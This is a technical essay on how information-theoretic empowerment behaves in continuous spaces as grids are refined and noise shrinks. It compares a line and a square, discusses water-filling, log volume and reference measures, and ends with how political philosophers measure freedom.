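A line in a plane has no area, so an outcome confined to it has no density per square metre, and the usual differential entropy does not exist. Koliander and colleagues instead define entropy with density per metre on a line or curve and density per square metre on a surface. Rotating the set does not change this entropy. For an outcome spread evenly over the line state, it equals log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

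They prove a version of the slope rule for actions, outcomes and pairs that have whole-number dimensions m₁, m₂ and m and suitable densities. If m = m₁ + m₂, the mutual information is h(S) − h(S|A), provided the entropies involved are finite. If m is smaller than m₁ + m₂, the mutual information is infinite. They interpret the infinite case as action and outcome sharing at least one dimension, so a real-valued component of one can be reconstructed from the other.

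Randomness in the outcome does not by itself guarantee a finite limit. Koliander and colleagues consider a random point on a circle. Its horizontal coordinate leaves two possible vertical coordinates, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. But the mutual information between the coordinates is infinite, because each coordinate has one dimension and so does the pair. Likewise, if an agent sets the horizontal position of a robot's hand on a circle and a coin flip picks the upper or lower half, the vertical position still carries infinite information about the setting, because the coin only chooses between two exact points.

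### From mutual information to capacity

Everything so far applies to a fixed distribution of actions. Empowerment uses the most favourable distribution, which may be different on each grid. Let C_ε be the capacity when the modeller rounds outcomes to cells of side ε, and let C be the capacity without rounding. On nested grids,

lim C_ε = sup over ε of [sup over p(a) of I(A;S_ε)]
= sup over p(a) of [sup over ε of I(A;S_ε)]
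= sup over p(a) of I(A;S) = C.

The first step holds because subdividing a grid never lowers C_ε. The order of the two suprema does not matter because either order gives the supremum over all pairs of a grid and an action distribution. By Dobrushin's theorem, the supremum over grids for a fixed action distribution is I(A;S).

Capacity therefore has a continuum limit exactly when C is finite. C can be infinite even if the mutual information converges for each distribution that an agent might plausibly use. If the agent that stops a marker at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on uses only the first k points, all equally often, the mutual information converges to log k. Since k has no upper limit, the capacity is infinite. On a grid, the capacity grows very slowly as the cells shrink, and is only log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, with cells of width 0.0001.

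A capacity calculation on a computer usually also requires a finite list of actions, and the length of the list limits the score. With 100 targets, the line state cannot score more than log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, however fine the outcome grid. Adding targets between the existing ones raises the score, but the score is sure to approach C only if the listed actions come arbitrarily close to every possible action and a small change in the action causes only a small change in the distribution of outcomes. Under these conditions, distributions over the listed actions can approximate any distribution of actions arbitrarily closely, and the corollary in Lessa's paper ensures that the mutual information does not settle below C.

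Without the second condition, the list may miss an important action. Suppose a dial opens a door only when it is set to exactly one third of a turn. A list of halves, quarters, eighths and so on gets arbitrarily close to this setting but never includes it, so the capacity computed from the list never accounts for the door opening.

If the starting state Z is also rounded, the modeller computes a conditional mutual information, I(A;S|Z), and the order of refinement can matter. Austin gives an example with two independent, infinite sequences of coin tosses, X and Y, where Z contains both sequences. Z determines X and Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. But suppose that at stage i the rounded Z contains only the first i tosses of X and whether the two coins matched in each of the first 2i rounds. In rounds i + 1 to 2i, either toss then reveals the other. The conditional mutual information between the first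 2i tosses of X and of Y is therefore i bits, which grows without bound although the true value is zero. Refining Z completely before refining X and Y gives the right answer.

### The capacity of the line and the square

In the running example, suppose chance spreads the outcome evenly over an interval of width w centred on the target. The noise acts along the line in the line state and independently on each coordinate in the square state. The agent may choose only targets that guarantee an outcome inside the line or square. This is stricter than letting gusts carry the marker past the edge. With w = 1 metre, the agent can target only the centre of the square, not its four corners.

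Suppose that the grid starts at the edge of each set, that cells of width ε and intervals of width w both fit into it a whole number of times, and that the larger of ε and w is a whole multiple of the smaller. The capacities in bits are then

C_line = log₂(100 / max(ε, w)) and C_square = 2·log₂(1 / max(ε, w)).

When the cells are at least as wide as the noise, the agent can aim at the centre of any cell and be sure of hitting it. It can therefore select any of the 100/ε cells on the line, which gives the maximum possible mutual information, log₂(100/ε). When the cells are narrower than the noise, the agent can use 100/w targets whose intervals of possible outcomes lie side by side, so every outcome identifies its target. No other choice of targets does better, because h(S) is at most log₂ 100 and h(S|A) is always log₂ w. The same reasoning applies to each coordinate of the square.

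With w = 0.1 metres, the line's score levels off at log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, and the square's at log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The table compares these scores with the logarithm of the cell count.

| Cell size ε (metres) | Line: log₂ of count | Line: capacity | Square: log₂ of count | Square: capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| 0.01 | 13.29 | 9.97 | 13.29 | 6.64 |
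| 0.001 | 16.61 | 9.97 | 19.93 | 6.64 |

By count, the square ranks above the line on grids finer than 1 centimetre, but by capacity the line ranks higher on every grid in the table. As the grid is refined, the line's lead in capacity converges to 3.32 bits, because the agent has ten times as many distinguishable targets on the line as in the square.

The noise width now has the role that cell size had in the count. The limiting capacities are equal when 100/w = 1/w², or w = 0.01 metres, which is also the cell width at which the counts tie. If the noise is narrower than that, the square has the higher capacity. The ranking in the limit therefore depends on how accurately the agent can place the marker, which is a property of the agent and its surroundings, and no longer on how finely the modeller divides the space.

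Each grid in the table subdivides the cells of the previous one. A grid that doesn't do this can give a lower score even though it has more cells. For example, if we cut the line into 1,500 cells, each cell is two thirds as wide as the noise, so every attempt spreads its outcome over at least two cells. The agent does best by covering one cell completely and half of another, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the cell even for someone who knows the target. The capacity is log₂ 1,500 − 0.92, or 9.63 bits, a third of a bit less than with 1,000 cells. These dips become negligible on much finer grids.

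### Outcomes with pure noise or an exact coordinate

Suppose a storm carries the marker to a random point of the square, whatever the agent does. A score that counts every cell where the marker may land is as high as it would be for an agent with perfect control. With cells 1 millimetre wide, there are a million of them, or 19.93 bits. The entropy of the rounded outcome is also 19.93 bits, but knowing the action does not reduce it, so the mutual information is zero. This is true on every grid and for every distribution of actions, so the capacity is also zero.

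Now let the agent control the marker's vertical position exactly, while noise of width 0.1 metres still affects the horizontal position. On grids finer than the noise, the capacity is

log₂(1/0.1) + log₂(1/ε) = 3.32 + log₂(1/ε).

The mutual information grows by 3.32 bits with each tenfold refinement of the grid and has no finite limit. At ε = 0.01 it equals the 9.97 bits of the noisy line state, and on finer grids it is higher. No amount of noise in the horizontal coordinate would make it converge, because the vertical coordinate alone carries infinite information about the agent's choice.

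An exact coordinate in the state can make empowerment infinite even if nobody cares about that coordinate. For example, suppose a simulated robot's state includes the exact value of its last motor command, which can be any real number in some range. The robot then has infinite empowerment in every state, even if the motor is disconnected from its wheels.

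## Systems with no noise or very little noise

Without noise, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so it grows without bound as the grid becomes finer. Its ranking of the line and the square reverses at the same cell size as the count's ranking does. With a little noise, empowerment converges to a finite limit, but which of two states ranks higher can depend on the amount of noise.

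### Deterministic systems

Suppose every action has exactly one outcome. On a grid with cell size ε, anyone who knows the action also knows the cell, so H(S_ε|A) = 0 and

I(A;S_ε) = H(S_ε) − H(S_ε|A) = H(S_ε).

The entropy of a variable with N(ε) possible values is at most log N(ε), and it reaches this maximum when all the values are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action for each reachable cell and using these actions equally often. The capacity is therefore

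C_ε = log N(ε).

Salge and colleagues give this argument for finite worlds in their 2013 survey. It also applies to a continuous world with a bounded reachable set, because a grid divides that set into finitely many cells, each counted as one outcome. Extra actions that lead to the same cell do not raise the score.

If there is no wind in the running example, H(S_ε|A) is zero on every grid, so subtracting it cancels none of the growth that comes from refining the grid. Empowerment therefore grows exactly as the logarithm of the cell count does, and the square overtakes the line once the cells are narrower than 1 centimetre.

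Without a grid, the score is infinite, because each binary digit of the outcome gives one more bit of information about the action. The score is infinite for a 100-metre line, a line one thousandth of a millimetre long and a square, so they cannot be ranked by their final scores.

### Infinite empowerment with a chance of failure

Empowerment can be infinite even if an observer often can't learn anything about the agent's choice from the outcome. Ji and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. An agent starts in state s and chooses one of K skills, which are rules for selecting actions. Skill z immediately takes the agent to a state s_z unique to that skill, where the agent stays forever. An observer looks at the state after a random number of steps.

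With probability 1 − γ, the observer looks before the agent has moved, sees s and learns nothing. With probability γ, the observer sees s_z and knows which skill the agent chose. If the agent uses all K skills equally often, the mutual information is γ log K, the most that K skills can provide here. For example, 1,024 skills give 9 bits if γ = 0.9.

To make the system continuous, Ji and colleagues replace the numbered skills with a parameter z that takes any value from 0 to 1. Each value again leads to its own state. If we divide this range into n equal segments, then whenever the agent moves, an observer can tell from the state it reaches which segment z came from, so the mutual information is at least γ log n. Since this holds for every n, the mutual information is infinite.

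The proof works for any γ greater than zero. If the target states form a line of length 1, away from the starting state, the score on a grid is γ log(1/ε). The chance of looking too early therefore only reduces the slope in log(1/ε) from 1 to γ.

The size of the region does not matter either. Ji and colleagues also show that arbitrarily many distinguishable skills can lead to states arbitrarily close to one another. An agent that can move a marker only a tiny distance, but with perfect precision, has infinite empowerment.

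### Finite lists of actions

Simulations usually give the agent a finite list of actions, so they seldom produce infinite scores, but they can give almost every state the same score. With N_A actions available at each of n steps, there are (N_A)^n action sequences, so empowerment cannot exceed n·log N_A. In a deterministic continuous system, two different sequences usually lead to slightly different states. Once the grid cells are small enough to separate these outcomes, every starting state from which all the sequences end differently scores exactly n·log N_A.

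*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes this problem in simulated control tasks. In one task, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The agent chooses among five actions at each of three steps, which gives 125 sequences. Without noise, a state in which every sequence had a different outcome would score log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, whether the pendulum was hanging down or standing up. In another task, a two-link robot chooses among three actions at each of five steps, so the maximum is log₂ 243, or 7.92 bits. If every state had the maximum score, an agent could not use empowerment to choose its actions.

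The paper addresses this by adding artificial Gaussian noise, with a variance of 0.01 in each state variable for the pendulum. Sequences with similar outcomes then become hard to tell apart, and states again receive different scores. An agent that always moved towards the higher score swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced without being given that goal.

Even without noise, a finite list of actions can give different states different scores if some sequences have exactly the same outcome. In a third task, the agent rides a bicycle. Once the bicycle has fallen, no action makes any difference, so the agent's empowerment is zero on every grid.

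However, a tiny change in the system can remove an exact coincidence. Suppose a marker on a track moves one unit left or right at each of ten steps. Its final position depends only on how many moves were to the right, so the 1,024 possible sequences lead to just 11 positions, and the score is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Now suppose the marker also slips 0.1 per cent of the way back to the centre before each move. The order of the moves now matters, and each sequence ends at a different position. On a fine enough grid, the score rises to 10 bits, even though the positions still lie in 11 clusters, each less than a tenth of a unit wide.

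### Refining actions and outcomes in a different order

A modeller can refine the list of actions as well as the grid of outcomes. Without noise, the order affects the comparison between states. Suppose the agent has m targets, spread evenly over the line or the square. The number of different cells it can reach is the smaller of m and N(ε), so its empowerment is

C = log min(m, N(ε)).

The table gives this score in bits for two values of m.

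| Cell size ε (metres) | Line, 10,000 targets | Square, 10,000 targets | Line, 1,000,000 targets | Square, 1,000,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.97 | 6.64 | 9.97 | 6.64 |
| 0.01 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| 0.001 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 16.61 | 19.93 |
| 0.0001 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 19.93 | 19.93 |

With 10,000 targets, the line scores higher on coarse grids, and the states tie on every grid with cells of 1 centimetre or less. With a million targets, the square scores higher when the cells are 1 millimetre wide, but the states tie again when the cells are 0.1 millimetres wide.

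If the modeller refines the outcomes first, both scores settle at log m. Adding targets afterwards raises both equally, so they stay tied however many targets there are. If the modeller adds targets first, the scores become log N(ε), and the square's lead then grows without limit as the cells shrink. Both scores end up infinite in either order.

These calculations give both states the same number of targets. A modeller could instead place targets a distance δ apart in both, which gives the line 100/δ targets and the square 1/δ². The ranking then flips at δ = 1 centimetre, even if the outcome grid is infinitely fine. The spacing of the actions has the same effect here as the cell size had in the count.

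With enough noise, it doesn't matter whether the modeller refines the line or the square first. When the noise width is 0.1 metres, the agent needs only 1,000 suitably placed targets on the line and 100 in the square to reach full capacity. Targets beyond these add nothing, so the line's lead settles at 3.32 bits.

### Letting the noise shrink

With noise, the limiting capacities of the line and the square are equal at a noise width w of 1 centimetre, and the square's is larger when the noise is narrower. At w = 1 millimetre, the line has 16.61 bits and the square has 19.93. These scores are continuum limits, so refining the grid will not change them, yet they equal the noiseless scores on a grid of 1-millimetre cells.

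The reason is that the agent's best targets form a grid of their own. *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel* (Stapmanns, Eilers and colleagues, 2025) describes the best choice when the agent can aim anywhere in an interval and the noise is uniform over a fixed width. The paper credits this part of its theorem to Oettli. If the noise width fits into the interval a whole number of times, the agent should choose with equal probability among targets spaced one noise width apart, with one at each end of the interval. The ranges of possible outcomes then touch without overlapping, as cells do.

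When w is 1 millimetre, this gives 100,000 targets on the line and a million in the square.

If the noise width does not fit exactly, Stapmanns and colleagues show that the best targets form two interleaved rows. Each row has a spacing of one noise width, and the rows start from opposite ends of the interval. Let n be the whole part of L/w, where L is the length available for outcomes, and let ρ be the remaining fraction. Inserting these targets into the formula for mutual information gives

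C = (1 − ρ)·log n + ρ·log(n + 1).

For example, when the noise has a width of 0.3 metres, the capacity is 1.72 bits for each coordinate of the square. The formula shows that capacity rises smoothly as the noise shrinks, although the number of targets in use jumps.

A finite set of actions also tends to be best under other kinds of noise. Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, note that a continuous channel typically reaches its capacity with a limited number of distinct inputs. They derive a law for how this number grows as the noise falls towards zero and the best inputs approach a continuum. A finite list of actions may therefore be long enough at one noise level but too short at a lower one. With 10,000 targets in each state, both scores in the running example stop rising once w falls below 1 centimetre.

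The effects of thin reachable sets also carry over from counting. If the line is really a strip 1 centimetre wide, its capacity at noise widths that fit into both sides is

log₂(100/w) + log₂(0.01/w) = 2·log₂(1/w).

This equals the square's capacity, so the two states tie at every such noise width instead of the square ranking higher. If the noise is wider than the strip, being able to move slightly sideways gives the agent no more distinguishable outcomes.

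### Limited power and water-filling

Some directions of movement are easier to control than others. A standard way to take this into account is to assume Gaussian noise and approximate the system by a linear one, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) do in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*. They write

S = T·A + Z,

where the action A and the outcome S are lists of numbers, T is a matrix and Z is the noise. They also limit the average squared size of the action to a value P, which they call power, although it need not be power in the physical sense. Without such a limit, the agent could use ever larger actions, with outcomes so far apart that the noise would hardly matter, and empowerment would be infinite.

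A standard decomposition of T separates the system into independent directions. Direction i has a gain g_i, which means that an action of size 1 in this direction moves the outcome by g_i. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the capacity is

C = max Σᵢ ½·log₂(1 + g_i²·P_i/σ²),

where the agent divides its power P into non-negative amounts P_i. The formula printed in the 2012 paper has g_i in place of its square. The square is correct, because multiplying a signal by g_i multiplies its power by g_i².

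The best division of power is known as water-filling because it matches how P units of water would settle in a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor's height in direction i is σ²/g_i², so it is lower where the gain is higher. Each direction receives power equal to the depth of water above its part of the floor, and directions where the floor rises above the surface receive none.

This division is optimal because the benefit of a little more power in direction i is proportional to 1/(P_i + σ²/g_i²). The denominator is the height of the water's surface, which is the depth P_i plus the height of the floor, σ²/g_i². If the surface were higher in one direction than in another, the agent could increase the total by moving some power to the lower one.

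A lopsided state has gains of 10 and 0.1, and a balanced state has gains of 3 and 3. Both have P = 1. When σ = 1, the floor in the lopsided state has heights of 0.01 and 100, so all the power goes to the stronger direction, and the capacity is ½·log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits. The balanced state divides its power equally and has a capacity of log₂ 5.5, or 2.46 bits. When the noise is low enough, the balanced state has the higher capacity.

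| Noise level σ | Lopsided state (bits) | Balanced state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.46 |
| 0.1 | 6.64 | 8.82 |
| 0.01 | 12.30 | 15.46 |

To find the crossing point, we set the two capacities equal while the lopsided state is still using only one direction:

1 + 100/σ² = (1 + 4.5/σ²)².

This gives σ² = 20.25/91, so σ is about 0.47.

### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a state is the number of directions that receive power. The balanced state has an effective dimension of 2 at every noise level. The lopsided state has an effective dimension of 1 until σ falls to about 0.1, when water-filling first allocates power to the weak direction. That direction receives 0.005 per cent of the power at σ = 0.1 and 49.5 per cent at σ = 0.01.

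Once the signal in a direction is well above the noise, each halving of σ adds about 1 bit for that direction. As σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the balanced state therefore gains 6.4 bits and the lopsided state only 3.3. Between 0.1 and 0.01, the lopsided state gains 5.7 bits, because its second direction has come into use. At lower noise levels, the balanced state's lead settles at log₂(9/1), or 3.17 bits, where 9/1 is the ratio of the two states' products of gains and so, in effect, a ratio of areas.

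The box dimension would be 2 for both states if the gain in the second direction were nonzero, however small. The effective dimension counts a direction only if the agent can use it at the given power and noise levels, so a guide rail's tiny sideways play doesn't count until the noise is low enough for the agent to use it.

Salge and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a simulated pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed. They varied the power P and kept the noise σ fixed, but the capacity depends only on P/σ², so multiplying P by 100 has the same effect as dividing σ by 10. As the power increased, some pairs of states swapped places in the ranking. In simulations with a time step of 0.7, a new ridge of high scores appeared around the hanging position, and a pendulum that followed the scores stayed there instead of swinging up. It was physically able to reach the top,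 because at every power level they tested, it did so with some choice of time step.

They attribute the reversal to the second direction coming into use, and suspect that it reflects a real change in the pendulum. The reversal roughly coincides with the point at which the motor becomes strong enough to move the pendulum to any state without first swinging it back and forth. But their linear approximation also becomes less accurate at high power, so some of the change in the scores may be approximation error.

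### Where the noise level comes from

A modeller can make a grid as fine as the computer allows, but this doesn't remove noise from the real system. In the earlier comparison between the 1-metre square and a line from the Earth to the Moon, the square would have the higher capacity only if noise moved the marker by less than 2.6 nanometres. If the wind moves it by a centimetre, the line has more distinguishable targets, however fine the grid is.

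Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, distinguish process noise, which disturbs the system as it moves, from sensor noise, which disturbs the reading of its state. Their variances add to give the total measured noise. A better sensor reduces only the sensor noise, so empowerment stays finite even with perfect sensors if process noise affects every direction the agent controls.

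Improving a sensor can still reverse a ranking. Suppose process noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both the lopsided and balanced states. The total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 1), about 1.04, and the lopsided state leads by 3.27 bits to 2.36. With a perfect sensor, only the process noise remains, and the balanced state leads by 5.67 bits to 5.06, although what the agent can do to the world hasn't changed. This is the intended result for empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, since they wanted to measure control that the agent can perceive. Anyone who wants to measure control alone would have to leave out sensor noise, and would then need process noise to keep the score finite.

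Empowerment depends on which variables the sensor measures as well as how precisely it measures them. Salge and colleagues mapped the pendulum's empowerment with 36 bins for the angle and no bins, 2 bins or 20 bins for the speed. The map was very simple without speed bins, but with 20 it resembled the one they obtained by assuming Gaussian noise.

Other agents can also be a source of noise. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulate two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon and a flock of 125 agents. When they calculate one agent's empowerment, they treat the other agents' actions as noise, along with a fixed amount of sensor noise. An agent's score can therefore rise because its neighbours have become weaker, even if its own abilities and sensors haven't changed.

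Each agent's sensor in these simulations reads only an angle, so its effective dimension is at most 1. With one direction, the capacity is ½·log₂(1 + g²P/σ²), which is higher for the state with the larger gain g at every noise level. Reducing the same noise in two such states therefore cannot change their ranking, although the ranking can change if the neighbours' actions create more noise in one state than in the other.

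Salge and colleagues note in their 2013 survey that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level, so the modeller has to choose one. Computers round numbers, typically to about 16 significant digits, but this rounding is far too fine to prevent the problems of a noiseless system. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* suggests interpreting artificial noise as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. Shah and colleagues add sensor noise partly for realism and partly to keep the capacity finite.

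Neither reason determines how much noise to add. According to *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, too little noise brings every state's score close to the maximum, while too much hides the differences between actions. The right amount also depends on the horizon and the time step. The paper had no systematic method for choosing the noise and set it by trial and error for each task, using a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the gymnast robot, and 0.001 for the bicycle. The successful balancing shows that a useful noise level exists for each of these tasks, but not how the ranking would change at other levels.

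The modeller must also decide how much noise to add to each variable. The noise added to the pendulum had the same variance in the angle, in radians, as in the speed, in radians per second. If the angle had been in degrees and the variance had kept the same numerical value, the noise in the angle would have been 57 times smaller. When the noise is physical, mutual information does not depend on units, because a change of units rescales the noise along with the signal. With artificial noise, this holds only if the modeller rescales the noise too.

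## Replacing the count with a volume

On a fine grid, the logarithm of the cell count is close to d·log(1/ε) + log V, and only the first term grows as the cells shrink. Subtracting it leaves a score with a continuum limit:

log N(ε) − d·log(1/ε) → log V.

The limit is the logarithm of the set's length, area or volume, depending on its dimension. It is usually called log volume in all three cases.

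### Equal and unequal dimensions

The subtraction works well for comparing sets of the same dimension. With cells 1 millimetre wide, a 100-metre line along one of the grid's axes scores 16.61 bits by count and a 50-metre line scores 15.61. Subtracting log₂ 1,000 from each leaves 6.64 and 5.64 bits, and any other grid that fits the lines gives the same two results. A modeller who knows the lengths can compute these scores without a grid, which also removes the effect of a line's direction on its score.

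Across dimensions the subtraction fails. The line and the square both lie in a plane, so suppose we subtract 2·log(1/ε) from each. The square's score settles at log 1, which is zero. The line's score becomes

log(100/ε) − 2·log(1/ε) = log 100 − log(1/ε),

which falls without limit as ε shrinks. A line has an area of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A line from the Earth to the Moon gets the same score, and so does an agent that cannot move the marker at all. If we subtract only log(1/ε), the line settles at 6.64 bits, but the square's score now grows without bound.

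The robot arm from the discussion of counting has the same problem. Locking its elbow sends the log area of the hand's reachable set to minus infinity. Locking the shoulder as well is a further loss, but the score stays at minus infinity.

Another option is to subtract from each state's score the term for that state's dimension. This leaves finite scores of log 100 for the line and log 1 for the square. But comparing them means comparing a length with an area, so the result depends on the unit of length.

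| Unit | Length of the line | Area of the square | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 100 | 1 | Line |
| Centimetre | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| Millimetre | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Square |

These are also the cell counts for cells 1 metre, 1 centimetre and 1 millimetre wide, because an area in square millimetres is the number of 1-millimetre cells that fit into it. Choosing a unit of area is therefore equivalent to choosing a cell size.

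Changing the unit of length does not affect how sets of equal dimension rank against each other. Going from metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits to the score of every line and 13.29 bits to the score of every area, so the difference in score between two lines, or between two areas, stays the same.

### Log volume as empowerment without noise

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use log volume to teach simulated robots to avoid collisions. They wanted to use empowerment, but without noise it is infinite, because the second term of h(S) − h(S|A) is minus infinity in every state. They drop this term and define the empowerment of a deterministic agent as

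E(s) = max h(S), over all distributions of actions.

If the agent can spread its outcomes evenly over the reachable set, E(s) is the log volume of that set.

To justify dropping the term, they add a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the outcome. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty comes from the noise alone, so in one dimension

C ≈ max h(S) − log(σ√(2πe)).

The subtracted term is the same in every state, so it does not affect the ranking. Daubt and Redder write this formula as an equality, but it is exact only if the first term is the entropy of the noisy outcome, which is slightly more spread out than the noiseless one. If the reachable set has full dimension, the discrepancy vanishes as the noise shrinks.

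For the line it does not vanish. Suppose gusts spread the marker evenly over a width w both along the line and across it. If the agent spaces its targets w apart and uses them equally often, the outcomes fill a strip 100 metres long and w wide. The capacity is

C = log(100·w) − 2·log w = log(100/w).

When w is 1 millimetre, the two terms are −3.32 and −19.93 bits, and the capacity is 16.61 bits. Replacing the first term with its value without noise would give minus infinity. Log area therefore ranks the line below the square at every noise level, while capacity ranks the line above the square until the noise is narrower than 1 centimetre.

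Even when both sets have full dimension, log volume gives the same ranking as capacity only if the noise is narrow compared with the thinnest part of either set. A strip 100 metres long and 1 centimetre wide has the same area as the square, but ten times as many distinguishable targets when the noise is 10 centimetres wide. The noise must also be equal in the two states. If two squares are identical but the gusts are twice as wide in one, that square's capacity is 2 bits lower.

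In their main result, Daubt and Redder apply the definition to a system that moves in continuous time among obstacles. The score is the log volume of the states that the system can reach within the horizon without hitting anything. Their proof assumes that the controls can be chosen so that the final state has a uniform density over the reachable set, with respect to volume in all n dimensions of the state space. If the reachable set has fewer than n dimensions, the final state has no such density. For example, the two masses joined by a spring have four state variables but a two-dimensional reachable set. Its four-dimensional volume is zero from every starting state, so the score would be minus infinity everywhere.

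The implemented algorithm is less exposed to this problem. It simulates a sample of control sequences and keeps only the final positions, not the velocities. It then takes the volume of the convex hull of these positions (the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all) and subtracts the hulls around clusters of collision endpoints. A convex hull in space has positive volume unless all the points lie in one plane, but it can include places the agent cannot reach. For example, if an agent on a plane moves exactly one unit in any direction, its reachable set is a circle, which has zero area, but the convex hull is a disc with area π.

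### The maze and the drone

The robots learned by trial and error from a reward that rises towards 1 as they approach a target. Daubt and Redder multiplied this task reward, r, by the log volume:

reward = r·log(c·V),

where V is the collision-free volume and c is a safety coefficient chosen by the user. The reward is positive only if V is greater than 1/c, so a smaller c requires more room to manoeuvre. (The paper gives the threshold as c, which does not fit the formula.)

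The unit matters even though every reachable set has the same dimension. The formula equals r·(log V + log c), and changing from metres to centimetres multiplies a three-dimensional volume by a million. If the user forgets to divide c by a million, the sum in brackets grows by the same large constant for every state. The ranking by volume alone stays the same, but the task reward dominates the product, so the robot has less reason to keep its distance from walls.

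In the first experiment, a ball had to get through a maze with a short, narrow path and a longer, wide one. When trained on the task reward alone, the ball took the narrow path and collided more often than when the volume term was added, which led it to take the wide path. The second experiment used a simulated drone and an obstacle whose width and position varied. Daubt and Redder tested each trained drone on 100 maps.

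| Training reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82% | 6.56 |
| With volume, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 |
| With volume, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 |
| With volume, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 |

The drone with the safest setting, c = 0.5, also spent 86 per cent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone trained without the term. The volume estimate needed only 150 simulated paths for these results, each one second long.

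This is good evidence that reachable volume is a useful warning signal for a robot near obstacles, but it doesn't show that volume is better than other measures of power, because the only comparison was with a drone that had no such term. Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they did not compare their method with the best alternatives, run significance tests or try it on real hardware. The experiment also avoids the difficulty with dimension. A drone in open air can move in all three directions from any position, so a count on a fine grid would rank its states in much the same order as volume does.

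### Coordinates and reference measures

A change of unit stretches every part of a set by the same factor, but other changes of coordinates stretch some parts more than others and can reverse a ranking even when the dimensions are equal. Suppose a trolley weighs 1 kilogram. In one state, the agent can give it any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and in another any speed from 10 to 15. The first range is twice as long. But a modeller could equally describe the trolley by its kinetic energy, which is half the square of its speed. The ranges are then 0 to 50 joules and 50 to 112.5 joules, and the second is longer. Speed and energy give the same information about the trolley, and refining either grid does not remove the disagreement.

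The physicist Edwin Jaynes worked on this defect of differential entropy in the 1960s. Claude Shannon had obtained the formula by putting an integral in place of the sum in the discrete version. Jaynes instead started from n separate points and let them become denser, so that the fraction of points near x approaches a fixed density m(x). Each point near x then stands for a region of size about 1/(n·m(x)), and the entropy is approximately

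H ≈ log n − ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

Jaynes dropped the log n term, which grows without bound, as d·log(1/ε) does in the counting law. The remaining expression is finite under mild conditions. It also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies p and m by the same factor. This approach is called the limiting density of discrete points. The density m defines a reference measure, which assigns a weight to each region of outcome space.

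We can turn Jaynes's formula into a score for power by letting the agent choose p to maximise it. Inside the reachable set R, the best choice is to make p proportional to m. The ratio p/m is then 1/m(R) everywhere in R, where m(R) is the total weight of the set, and the score is

log m(R).

Up to a constant, log volume is the special case in which each region's weight is proportional to its size. For the trolley, a reference measure spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 15 gives the two states weights of 0.67 and 0.33, while one spread evenly over energies from 0 to 112.5 gives them weights of 0.44 and 0.56. Either pair of weights stays the same under a change of coordinates, as long as the reference measure is transformed too. But someone has to choose the measure, and a modeller who uses a grid of equal cells has already chosen one.

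Physical noise can make the choice instead. If the noise has a small width w(x) that varies slowly from place to place, there are about 1/w(x) distinguishable targets per unit of length near x, and the capacity is approximately

C ≈ log ∫ dx/w(x), over the reachable set.

This is the same score with a reference measure proportional to 1/w(x). If the trolley's speed is always uncertain by 0.1 metres per second, the first state has 100 distinguishable targets and the second has 50, whether the modeller records speeds or energies.

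A reference measure can also give the line and the square finite scores, but only if it assigns weight to the line. Suppose it assigns α to each metre of the line and β to each square metre of the square. The line ranks higher if 100·α is greater than β. The modeller has to decide how many metres of track are worth a square metre of floor, because Jaynes's formula doesn't determine this.

### Freedom on a grid

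Political philosophers faced the same problem when they asked whether one person can be freer overall than another. Hillel Steiner proposed the fraction F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions open to a person and U is the number that other people prevent. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, describes the objection that neither number is finite. Opening a door can be divided into any number of smaller movements, so everyone seems to have infinitely many freedoms.

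In *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, Carter (1992) answers critics who thought that freedom could not be measured if it meant only the absence of physical obstacles. He argues that they misunderstood both measurement and what makes something a single action. According to Huseynli, Carter later answered the objection about subdivision with a grid. He divides space and time into equal finite cells and counts those that a person's body, or an object the person uses, can occupy. The cells should be smaller than any movement that the investigator cares about.

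Huseynli's example is a man who wants to visit a museum that opens only on weekdays. His freedom to visit is 5/7, or 0.71, when counted in days. Someone who cares about opening hours needs smaller cells. If the museum opens for eight hours each weekday, the fraction in hours is 40/168, or 0.24, and it stays at 0.24 in minutes or seconds. Steiner's fraction has a continuum limit here because the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate.

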